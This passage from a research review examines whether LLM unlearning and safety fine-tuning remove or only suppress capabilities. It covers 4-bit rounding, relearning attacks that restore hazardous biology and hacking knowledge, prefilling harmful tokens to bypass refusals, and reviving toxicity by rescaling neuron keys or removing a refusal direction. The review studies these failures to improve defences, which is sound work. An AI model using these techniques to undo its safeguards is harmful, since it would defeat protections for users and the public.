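| NPO | 48.0 / 5.0 | 47.6 / 39.1 |
| RMU | 87.2 / 1.3 | not reported |
| ATWU | 95.2 / 3.5 | 81.4 / 22.7 |

For the invented authors, the best methods removed nearly everything with little loss in the retained score. For the public figures, even ATWU lost over a fifth of that score. This may be because knowledge of real people came from pretraining, mixed in with everything else, whereas knowledge of the invented authors came from a separate round of fine-tuning afterwards. A habit such as insulting people also comes from pretraining, so the public-figure test is probably the better guide to how hard it would be to remove. But the two tests used different models, and each result comes from a single run.

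Even with perfect labels for which tokens to forget, gradient ascent on a 1-billion-parameter model removed only 47.4% of its score on the material to be forgotten, along with 7.9% of its score on the material to be retained. With the same labels and a different forget loss, $p^\beta\log p$, the figures were 90.2% and 3.9%. This loss stops lowering a token's probability *p* once it falls to $e^{-1/\beta}$, which limits the damage to the model. Much of the apparent conflict between forgetting and retaining therefore came from a poorly designed forget loss. Tuning mattered too, as RMU did far better on TOFU than earlier papers had reported once Yüce and colleagues adjusted its settings properly.

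Separating the tokens to unlearn from the tokens to retain is probably harder for habits than for facts. Both words in a sarcastic "well done" are also used in sincere replies, so neither is safe to suppress.

### How rounding brings knowledge back

Developers often save memory by storing a finished model's weights with fewer bits, called *quantization*. Four bits allow only 16 values within a block of weights. Quantization normally makes a model slightly worse, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that it can also undo unlearning.

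One study applied gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) to models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It tested each method alone and with each of two retain terms, which are added to the loss to preserve the model's other knowledge. Models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

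In the most striking case, gradient ascent with a KL retain term cut a model's word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter books to 13% of its original level. Rounding the unlearned model's weights raised its recall score to 75.6, which is 76% of the original model's score at full precision and about 89% of the 85.3 that the original scored after rounding. Before rounding, the unlearned model recalled about as much as a model that had never seen the books, which scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 after rounding.

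The next table gives scores on questions about the news articles, at full precision and then after 4-bit rounding.

| Model | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Never taught the forget set | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, KL retain term | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
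| NPO alone | 0 → 25.4 | 0 → 27.9 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
| NPO, KL retain term | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |

Rounding returned every model trained with a retain term almost to the rounded original. It restored the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove and repaired the accidental damage to performance on the retain set.

Rounding can bring knowledge back because it can erase the small weight changes made by unlearning. The 4-bit method divides the largest weight in a block by 8 to get the step size, then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of the step. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1. If unlearning then moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, so rounding undoes the change. With 8 bits the step is only 0.00625, and the two values remain different after rounding. It fits this explanation that 8-bit rounding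 barely changed the scores. GPTQ and AWQ, two more careful ways of rounding to 4 bits, brought back as much knowledge as the simple method.

This account is a little too simple, because rounding doesn't erase every small change. A weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 0.02 makes about a fifth of them jump by 0.1. The average change is still 0.02, but scattered large jumps have replaced a small, coordinated adjustment.

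Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a complementary explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning leaves the model at the bottom of a steep, narrow valley in the forget loss, so any small disturbance pushes it out. If the valley has curvature *H*, moving a weight by δ raises the loss by about ½*H*δ². A disturbance of 0.1 therefore raises it by 0.005 if the curvature is 1, but by 0.5 if the curvature is 100. When they plotted the two losses around an unlearned model, the forget loss was much steeper than the retain loss. But the plot covers only two random directions among billions, so it is suggestive at best.

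Rounding also weakened refusal training, which is closer to safety fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained to say they didn't know the answers to questions about certain famous people. The training had cut the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 25.7, and rounding raised it to 47.3. On adversarial questions, the score had fallen from 77.7 to 34.2, and rounding raised it to 66.9. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, refusal training had hardly lowered the score before rounding.

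### Retain terms or small training steps?

These results support premise 3 less strongly than they first appear to. All six methods used the same learning rate on the news articles, and knowledge returned almost completely in the models trained with a retain term. Gradient ascent alone damaged its model so badly that it couldn't have answered a question whatever its weights still contained, so NPO alone is the more informative comparison. It had no retain term either, yet rounding still brought back nearly half of the rounded original model's score on the forget set, so a retain term evidently isn't necessary for knowledge to return.

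Small training steps are the other possible cause. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Meta pretrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at up to 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues tried raising the learning rate to 0.0001, while updating only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. They kept the retain terms and in most cases gave them more weight, raising it from 2 to 20 for gradient ascent with a KL term. With that method, the rounded model's word-for-word recall of Harry Potter was 16.4 instead of 75.6, close to the never-taught model's 13.6. For NPO with training on the retain set, recall was zero instead of 66.0.

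A strong retain term is compatible with unlearning that survives rounding, provided that the weights move far enough. But large steps can damage the model's other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues used the higher learning rate on the whole network, three of four models lost nearly all their knowledge of the retain set. The fourth kept most of it, but its writing became more repetitive. They report these models only at full precision, so no experiment here completely isolates the effect of the learning rate. Still, the most likely explanation is that developers take small steps to protect the model's abilities, and the small steps make the unlearning fragile. If so, protecting those abilities does lead to suppression, but mostly through the low learning rate rather than the retain term.

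### Newer methods after rounding

Several teams have since designed unlearning methods to survive rounding. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the original weight matrix and train a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restriction lets them use learning rates of 0.0001 or more without destroying the model. They add the correction to the weights before rounding. With gradient ascent and a KL term on the Harry Potter books, both kinds of recall stayed near zero after 4-bit rounding. With NPO and training on the retain set, the rounded model's score on retained knowledge rose from 50.2 to 58.1.

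Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning, on the weights where it would do most harm, and update only some of the layers. On the news articles, their rounded models with a retain term scored between 28 and 34 on the forget set, slightly below the never-taught model's 36. But they scored only 32 to 39 on the retain set, compared with the never-taught model's 46.5, so unlearning that survived rounding still came with a loss of knowledge the models were meant to keep.

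In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the score on the forgotten news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8. The model that was never taught the articles scored 35.4 on the same test. On the Harry Potter books, rounding didn't raise either measure of recall.

Newer methods can therefore pass the rounding test that earlier ones failed. But rounding changes a model only slightly and isn't aimed at recovering the removed content, so a model that passes may still relearn that content quickly with further training.

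### A theory of deletion in continual learning

The experiments so far start from one finished model. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, ICML 2026) analyzes a model that keeps learning new tasks while people can ask for any earlier task to be deleted. At each task, training minimizes the new task's loss plus the plain squared penalty on the weights, with strength λ.

The goal is to match the model that the same sequence of training would have produced without the deleted tasks. In *certified unlearning*, Hu and colleagues add random noise to the weights before publishing them, so that nobody can reliably tell the published model from a retrained one with the same noise. Two small numbers, ε and δ, limit how reliably an observer could tell them apart.

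Let *F* be the average loss on the remaining tasks. Write $\tilde w$ for the published model, $w_{\text{re}}$ for the retrained one and $w^*$ for the best possible one. The total error then splits, on average, into two parts:

$$F(\tilde w)-F(w^*)=\underbrace{F(\tilde w)-F(w_{\text{re}})}_{\text{unlearning}}+\underbrace{F(w_{\text{re}})-F(w^*)}_{\text{continual learning}}$$

The split is simple algebra and doesn't imply any conflict. The conflict comes from λ, which affects both parts. Suppose developers do nothing about a deletion request except add noise. Hu and colleagues prove that after *k* further tasks, the deleted task still shifts the weights by at most

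$$\frac{G}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}\right)^{k}$$

where *G* is the greatest steepness of the loss and μ is its smallest curvature, here assumed to be positive. Set both to 1. With a weak penalty of λ = 1, the bound is 1 just after the model learns the task, 0.031 after five more tasks and 0.001 after ten. With a strong penalty of λ = 9, it is 0.11, then 0.066, then 0.039. The strong penalty lets each task make less of a mark, but the mark lasts much longer. Developers who strengthen the penalty to keep old tasks therefore also keep more of the old tasks they later want to delete.

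Hu and colleagues prove upper limits on both kinds of error and observe that different values of λ can be best for each, but they don't prove that every method must face this trade-off. Their second method largely avoids it. The method stores how far each task moved the weights, together with an estimate of the loss's curvature. When it receives a request to unlearn a task, it calculates how much of the task's original movement remains and subtracts it. For example, if a task moved a weight by 1 and one later task, with λ and curvature both equal to 1, halved the effect, the method subtracts 0.5.

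Both methods were tested on an image classifier that learned 30 tasks in sequence. After the deletions, the weights differed from the retrained ones by 0.084 with noise alone and by about 0.009 with the correction. The corrected models took less than a third of the time of retraining and were almost as accurate.

The basic idea partly carries over to language models. Pretraining is an old task that the model learned without any penalty, so by the earlier calculation for a single weight under elastic weight consolidation, a share λ/(μ + λ) of pretraining's influence on a weight would remain after one round of safety training.

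The guarantee is harder to carry over. The theory covers only the plain squared penalty, not replay or elastic weight consolidation, and it assumes that training reaches a minimum at every task. The total length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of weights. The classifier had about 420,000 trainable weights, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need noise roughly 130 times as long, all else being equal. The certificate also applies to data rather than behavior, so a certified model could still insult people if the remaining data contains insults.

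## What relearning tests show about unlearned models

A *relearning attack* is a harder test than rounding. Researchers briefly train the unlearned model on a small amount of text and check whether the removed content returns. A customer who fine-tunes the model for some ordinary purpose could also bring the content back by accident. Most of these tests give evidence on premise 4 (what is only suppressed can return) for knowledge, not for habits.

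In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by training models on similar facts, and Shengyuan Hu and colleagues did so by training on harmless data. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) recount both results in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. Researchers have since mostly studied which data bring the knowledge back and whether any unlearning method can prevent this.

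### How to read a relearning test

Suppose a model knows 100 facts about a small town, and after unlearning it can answer only 5 questions about them. Researchers retrain it on 20 of the facts and then ask about the other 80. If it now answers 60 of the 80, most of those facts must still have been stored, because the retraining didn't supply them.

If the model correctly answers only the 20 questions it was just trained on, it may have learned those facts afresh, as any model could. Its answers would be evidence of retained knowledge only if it learned the facts faster than a model that had never been trained on them.

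Even on the held-out questions, the unlearned model should be compared with a never-taught model. Given the same 20 facts, a never-taught model might correctly answer 8 of the other 80 questions, because some facts follow from others and because it can now make better guesses about the town. Only the remaining 52 of the unlearned model's correct answers would then be evidence of stored knowledge. If the unlearned model also answered about 8 correctly, it would have passed this particular test of removal.

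A model can pass a relearning test simply because unlearning damaged it. If it can no longer learn or answer anything, it will fail on the 80 held-out questions even if its weights still contain the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Researchers can check for this damage by testing the model's general knowledge, or by teaching it some new, harmless facts and seeing whether it learns them at a normal speed.

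The retraining data can come from the forget set, from related text (such as general biology, if the model has unlearned dangerous biology) or from unrelated text. The less related the data are to the removed content, the harder it is to attribute a recovery to new learning.

A never-taught model is easy to make when the facts are invented and the original model learned them in fine-tuning. Making one for facts from pretraining is very expensive, because it requires pretraining a second model without those facts. That is probably why most of the tests below don't have one.

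To test whether a model relearns a habit, researchers would use held-out provocations of a different kind from those in the retraining data. For example, they might retrain a model on insults about cooking and see whether it starts insulting people about football.

### Knowledge that comes back

Ataee and Triantafillou applied eleven unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and hacking. They briefly retrained each unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set. The table gives accuracy before and after this retraining for five of the methods. Random guessing would give about 0.25. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and gradient ascent here includes a KL retain term.

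| Method | Hazardous biology | Hacking | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.698 | 0.442 | 0.657 |
| RMU | 0.329 → 0.694 | 0.259 → 0.441 | 0.647 → 0.646 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 0.269 → 0.687 | 0.256 → 0.442 | 0.614 → 0.646 |
| NPO | 0.529 → 0.694 | 0.276 → 0.429 | 0.629 → 0.647 |
| SimNPO | 0.502 → 0.697 | 0.273 → 0.425 | 0.608 → 0.651 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.247 → 0.247 | 0.266 → 0.266 | 0.268 → 0.287 |

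Averaged over the two hazardous subjects, RMU gained 0.27, Adaptive-RMU 0.30 and NPO only 0.16. NPO gained less because it had forgotten less, so its smaller gain does not show that it is more robust. In biology, all four methods that left general knowledge mostly intact regained at least 97% of the accuracy they had lost.

Retraining also repaired accidental damage. Adaptive-RMU had cut accuracy on a small set of ordinary computer-security questions from 0.75 to 0.30, and retraining returned it to 0.75. With the news articles, rounding likewise restored both the knowledge targeted for removal and the knowledge lost by accident. This suggests that in both cases unlearning had blocked access to a whole area of knowledge without erasing much of it.

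The test did not compare the retrained model with one that had never been taught the material. Some of the 50 documents may contain answers to the test questions, but WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on hacking, far more than 50 documents could plausibly answer. A more serious concern is that the retraining adjusted the same kind of low-rank correction as the unlearning, in the same parts of the network, which may have made the unlearning easier to reverse.

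An experiment by Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, makes fresh learning an even less likely explanation. They used a close relative of RMU to unlearn hazardous biology and hacking together in Zephyr-7B. When the method used a random direction, as RMU does, accuracy on biology fell from 63.9% to 26.8%. After they retrained the model on just five documents about hacking, it rose to 58.1%. Documents about hacking don't teach biology, so nearly all of the biology knowledge must still have been in the model. Apparently the unlearning had installed one diversion for both subjects, so undoing it for hacking largely undid it for biology.

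The effect was weaker in the opposite direction. Five biology documents raised accuracy on biology to 59.0%, but accuracy on hacking rose only from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% in the original model.

Retraining on related text also recovered the forgotten knowledge. Dang and colleagues needed only a small number of samples from general biology papers and ordinary programming material, chosen to exclude the hazardous topics. Wikipedia text didn't recover it, probably because that text had also served as the retain set, so the model already behaved normally on it and more training changed the weights little.

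However, retraining on unrelated data can sometimes restore unlearned facts. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 100 facts about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They retrained it on 200 general questions and answers about subjects such as geography and sports. After unlearning with GradDiff, retraining raised the model's accuracy on those facts from 2% to 51%, compared with 76% for the original model. With RMU, accuracy rose only from 12% to 14%, which agrees with the Wikipedia result for RMU's close relative.

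So whether unrelated data restore forgotten knowledge depends on the unlearning method, and possibly on format. The general questions were similar in format to the forgotten ones, while the Wikipedia articles were not. The full title of *Rethinking Benign Relearning* calls syntax the "hidden driver" of such failures.

### Models that only look resistant

Gradient ascent, the last row of the first table, damaged the whole model. It reduced accuracy on hazardous subjects to the level of guessing, and retraining didn't raise it at all, but accuracy on general knowledge also fell from 0.657 to 0.268, which is close to guessing. Two other methods that wrecked the model gave similar results, with average gains from retraining of about 0.01 or less. Relearning tests can't show whether a model this damaged still has hazardous knowledge, so the lack of recovery isn't evidence that unlearning succeeded.

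A collapse does not prove that the knowledge is gone, either. Gradient ascent also reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing at everything, but the same retraining raised its accuracy on the hazardous subjects by 0.17, more than half of what it had lost.

Models that never forgot anything can also look resistant to relearning. Three of the methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested barely changed the Llama model, so it had nothing to regain, and retraining raised its accuracy by less than 0.01. A small gain is a good sign only if the model first lost the knowledge and kept its other abilities.

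Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning had changed the model's Fisher information on the forget set. Models with larger changes tended to regain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This may only be because models that changed very little had little accuracy to regain, but it still shows that a large internal change does not guarantee removal.

Dang and colleagues found a subtler kind of false resistance. In one version of their method, they replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful answers. Retraining on five biology documents then lowered biology accuracy from 29.7% to 25.3% instead of restoring it. General knowledge also fell, from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the retraining itself seems to have done some damage. But when they instead removed the main direction in which the unlearned model's activations differed from the original's, biology accuracy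 rose to 62.8%, almost the original level, which showed that the model still had the knowledge the relearning test had failed to detect.

A relearning test can give strong evidence that a model retains knowledge, but only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If one attempt fails to recover it, a different method might still succeed, and no finite set of tests can rule out every method.

### Methods that hold up better

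Singh and colleagues designed a method, JensUn, that did far better than the others on their historical facts. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set and to match the original model's outputs on the retain set. For both it uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *P* and *Q* through their average *M*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

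Unlike the KL divergence, this can never exceed log 2. It also starts gently. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the next word of "No idea". The total size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is

$$2(1-q)\ \text{ for KL},\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\ \text{ for JSD}$$

If *q* starts at 0.001, these come to about 2 and 0.007. The retain gradient is zero at the start, as it is with a KL retain term. A KL forget loss therefore changes the model a lot before the retain loss begins to counteract it, and in their experiments the quality of the model's replies never recovered. With JSD, the forget and retain gradients grow together.

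Singh and colleagues asked each model every question in many wordings and counted a fact as known if any wording produced the right answer. The next table gives the percentage of the 100 forgotten facts that each model knew. In each cell, the first number is for 200 steps of unlearning and the second is for 400. The last column compares the unlearned model's replies to ordinary requests, before any relearning, with the original model's. A score of 0.5 means they were equally good.

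| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After retain-set questions | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 / 1 | 51 / 48 | 53 / 53 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| KL loss | 1 / 2 | 40 / 43 | 51 / 51 | 0.36 / 0.38 |
| RMU | 12 / 11 | 14 / 14 | 24 / 23 | 0.37 / 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 23 / 3 | 0.48 / 0.53 |

The retain-set questions covered neighboring topics, such as other volcanic eruptions. Training on them restored nearly a quarter of the unlearned facts after 200 unlearning steps with JensUn, but only 3% after 400.

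Singh and colleagues also retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten facts themselves for two of the five historical events, then tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a separate test, they made a model unlearn 20 facts about the Salem trials and then retrained it on 2, 5 or 10 of them. Retraining never restored more than one of the other facts.

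Nine correct answers out of 60 is a good result, but if the original model knew 76% of these facts, as it did of the whole set, about a fifth of its knowledge returned. The model is unlikely to have learned these answers from the relearning data, because facts about one event don't reveal names and dates from another. Some of the nine could be lucky guesses, since the scoring gives the model many chances at each question. Testing a model that was never taught the facts would have shown how many lucky guesses to expect.

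Singh and colleagues compared JensUn with an earlier method meant to resist relearning, which combines NPO with *sharpness-aware minimization*. This technique seeks weights where small changes barely affect the loss, so it addresses the narrow valleys that Wang and colleagues blamed for the rounding problem. After relearning, the score of the model trained with the earlier method rose from 15% to 58%. However, they say they couldn't get the method to work on their data, and the model's reply quality was only 0.1 before relearning began. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs when it works.

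The clearest comparison with a never-taught model comes from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*. They left the unlearning losses alone and changed how training turns a gradient into a change in the weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, rescales every weight separately. In simplified form, it moves each weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Choi and colleagues instead treat each weight matrix as a whole. They write its gradient as $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, where Σ holds the strengths of the separate directions in the gradient, and then drop the strengths:

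$$\Delta W=-\eta\,UV^{\top}$$

A small example shows the difference:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{sign}(G)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad UV^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This gradient has two directions, (1, 1) with strength 4 and (1, −1) with strength 2. The sign-based step acts only on the first, while the matrix-based step acts equally on both. Choi and colleagues approximate the matrix-based step because computing it exactly for every matrix at every step would take too long.

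Researchers had models unlearn a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU, then retrained them on a random tenth of that forget set. They retrained a model that had learned only the retain set in the same way. They measured *extraction strength*, which is high when a model needs only a short opening to reproduce the rest of an answer.

With each of three unlearning losses (gradient difference, NPO and RMU), the matrix-based version ended with lower extraction strength than the AdamW version. With NPO, the matrix-based version stayed close to the never-taught model throughout the retraining. With RMU, extraction strength rebounded much more sharply under AdamW. Choi and colleagues suggest that the matrix-based updates had moved the model's internal activations on the forgotten material too far for a short retraining to bring them back. This is consistent with the evidence from rounding that unlearning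 is fragile when it changes the weights only slightly.

They don't say whether the score excludes the answers used for retraining. If it includes them, some of the rise is new learning, but the never-taught model would show the same rise, so the comparison still holds. A bigger limitation, shared by all tests on TOFU, is that knowledge from pretraining may be harder to remove than facts about invented authors.

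These results support premise 4 for most of the standard unlearning methods, where a little training brought back most of the knowledge. They don't show that unlearned knowledge always returns easily.

### Does stronger retention make relearning easier?

There is good reason to suspect that the retain term works against forgetting during unlearning. Retraining on the retain set applies the same training without the forget term to oppose it. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, this retraining restored about half of the facts that had been unlearned with GradDiff or the KL loss. This fits Patel and Qiu's point that training on the retain loss can undo unlearning.

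The useful comparisons keep the method fixed, because comparing different methods can't settle the question. JensUn had the best replies and the greatest resistance to relearning, while GradDiff did badly on both, but the two methods differ in much more than how strongly they protect old knowledge.

Singh and colleagues varied the weight on the retain term within each method. Raising it generally helped the models keep more of the knowledge they were meant to retain, but also left more of the forget set answerable, except with RMU, where the forget score barely changed. This is what premise 3 predicts, but it concerns how much the models forgot during unlearning, not how easily they relearned it.

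With JensUn, doubling the number of unlearning steps cut the share of facts revived by retain-set questions from 23% to 3%, while reply quality went from 0.48 to 0.53. The small improvement in quality could be noise, since it was measured on 300 requests, but there is no sign that more durable unlearning reduced quality. With the other three methods, doubling the steps hardly affected relearning. Longer training applies more of both the forget loss and the retain loss, so these results don't isolate the effect of stronger retention.

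Choi and colleagues compare optimizers while keeping the loss fixed. With NPO and RMU, switching from AdamW to the best matrix-based optimizer changed the models' general usefulness by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and relearning recovered less. So developers can make unlearning more durable without losing what they want to keep, at least for invented authors. But the optimizer also affects how far the weights move and how much the model forgets before relearning starts. With gradient difference on the larger of the two models, AdamW had barely removed the material, so comparing how well it stayed removed is rather meaningless.

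None of these comparisons changes only the strength of retention and then measures relearning. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes a method that would make that experiment fairly easy, because it sets an explicit limit, ε, on the retain loss. Before each forgetting step, the method trains on the retain set to repair any damage, then compares the retain loss with ε. When the loss exceeds ε by *r*, the weight λ on retention rises by ρ*r*, where ρ is a constant. When the loss is below ε, λ falls, but much more slowly. Researchers could lower ε step by step, keep everything else the same, and retrain each resulting model on the same data.

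They would have to merge BLADE's changes into the model's weights first. The method stores the changes as a separate low-rank correction, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as an advantage because developers can easily undo a mistake. But anybody who has both parts can also switch off the correction and recover all the forgotten knowledge without retraining.

The experiment would also need to compare models that had forgotten the same amount. A tighter budget will probably leave more facts answerable before relearning, so a higher score afterward could reflect incomplete forgetting instead of faster relearning. Researchers could stop each run when the model reached the same score on the forget set, but some runs would then be longer than others, and the JensUn results suggest that length matters too.

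## How deeply safety fine-tuning changes a model

Most relearning tests concern facts, but premise 4 also implies that safety fine-tuning leaves old behaviors easy to revive. Researchers often make this point by calling safety training "shallow". Different researchers use the word to mean that the training changes only the first few words of a reply, that it changes only a small part of the network, or that a few steps of further training can undo it. One of these can be true without the others; for example, a change could spread across every layer and still disappear after six training steps.

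### The first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety training makes a difference. They compared the chat versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the base models they came from. For 330 harmful requests, they had a GPT-3.5 model with disabled safeguards write harmful answers. They then fed each answer *y* to both models and measured how far the predictions diverged at each token position *k*:

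$$D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\bigr)$$

The divergence between the chat model and the base model was large at the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

Starting a reply with a refusal makes even a model with no safety training much less likely to give a harmful answer. The base Llama model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the harmful requests it was tested on. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base Gemma model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had presumably learned from web text that a reply that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only has to teach a model to start refusing. The safety-trained Llama chat model began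 96.1% of its replies with either "I cannot" or "I apologize".

An ordinary safety test can't detect this kind of shallowness. The probability of a harmful answer *h* is a product of two factors:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rest, given that token, a probability of 0.8. The model then produces the answer 40% of the time. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the rate falls to 0.08%, but anyone who can supply the first token still gets the harmful answer 80% of the time. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama's chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

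To fix this, they trained the model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful request, and half the time they inserted up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. After this training, the model gave harmful answers 2.8% of the time when supplied with the first five tokens of one, and 4.5% of the time with the first 40. It also diverged from the base model much further into harmful answers than before.

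Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four sets of requests. A version trained with the remedy refused more often, but still only 47 to 61% of the time.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found that models' internal activations still indicate harm well into a reply. In chat models, a short marker opens each of the assistant's turns. The researchers inserted this marker in the middle of replies and trained a linear classifier on the activations there, which distinguished harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the activations at the latest word of the reply did substantially worse. In most of the well-aligned models, inserting the marker also made the model stop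 and refuse. Without the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With it, the model refused over 95% of the time, even after 500.

This qualifies the claim of shallowness in one respect. These models can refuse deep into a reply, but the refusal depends on a cue that normally comes only at the start of a turn. The finding doesn't show that safety training removed anything, because a model should keep its ability to recognize harm. The internal signal of harm might not come from safety training either. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear classifier on the activations of GPT-2 medium, an early model with no safety training, and the classifier recognized toxic comments with 94% accuracy. Recognizing harm also doesn't guarantee refusal. In a DeepSeek model, the internal signal was nearly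 perfect, but inserting the marker restored refusals less reliably.

### A small part of the network

Lee and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 medium to see what happened to its toxic language. They trained it with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of replies, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

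The comparison with the reference model builds a kind of KL penalty into the loss.

Much of a transformer's computation happens in blocks that add up the contributions of many neurons:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i\sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here *x* is the model's internal state at the current token, and σ is now the neuron's activation function. The key $k_i$ determines when neuron *i* fires, and the value $v_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the internal state. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that push the model towards swearing and insults.

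DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic neurons' value vectors practically unchanged. Tiny adjustments in earlier layers had together shifted the internal state $x$ away from those neurons' keys. If $k_i\cdot x$ drops from 3 to 0.3, for example, the unchanged neuron contributes very little. Multiplying its key by ten brings the product back to 3. When Lee and colleagues did this to seven toxic neurons, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This took no retraining, so DPO had clearly suppressed the toxic behavior rather than removed it.

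In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with GPT-2 medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the 256 most toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model the activations those neurons would have after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 but only 2.5 to 16.5% in the newer models. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, slightly more than half of which reduced toxicity while the others increased it. Resetting seven neurons might therefore not revive toxic language in the newer models. But the values had barely changed in these models either, so the results change the explanation of how DPO bypasses toxic neurons but not the conclusion that it leaves them in place.

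A change can involve every neuron and still be simple if the small shifts add up to movement in one direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a model's activations can stop it from refusing requests, and adding that direction can make it refuse harmless ones (recounted in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026).

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why such a change can be so selective. The researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with a subject, much as a request might pair "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb". Safety training taught the model to give a blank answer to unsafe combinations and keep following the safe ones. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method that lowers the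 probability of the bad answer.

All three methods made a small change Δ*W* to the weight matrices examined. This change strongly affected unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on safe ones, and its output lay in directions that the original matrix *W* hardly used. Llama models showed similar patterns. Enlarging Δ*W* beyond its trained size made the supervised fine-tuned model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) while preserving its performance on safe inputs.

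The simplest change of this kind has one input direction *v* and one output direction *u*. For an internal state *a*, the new matrix gives

$$(W+u\,v^\top)\,a=Wa+(v\cdot a)\,u$$

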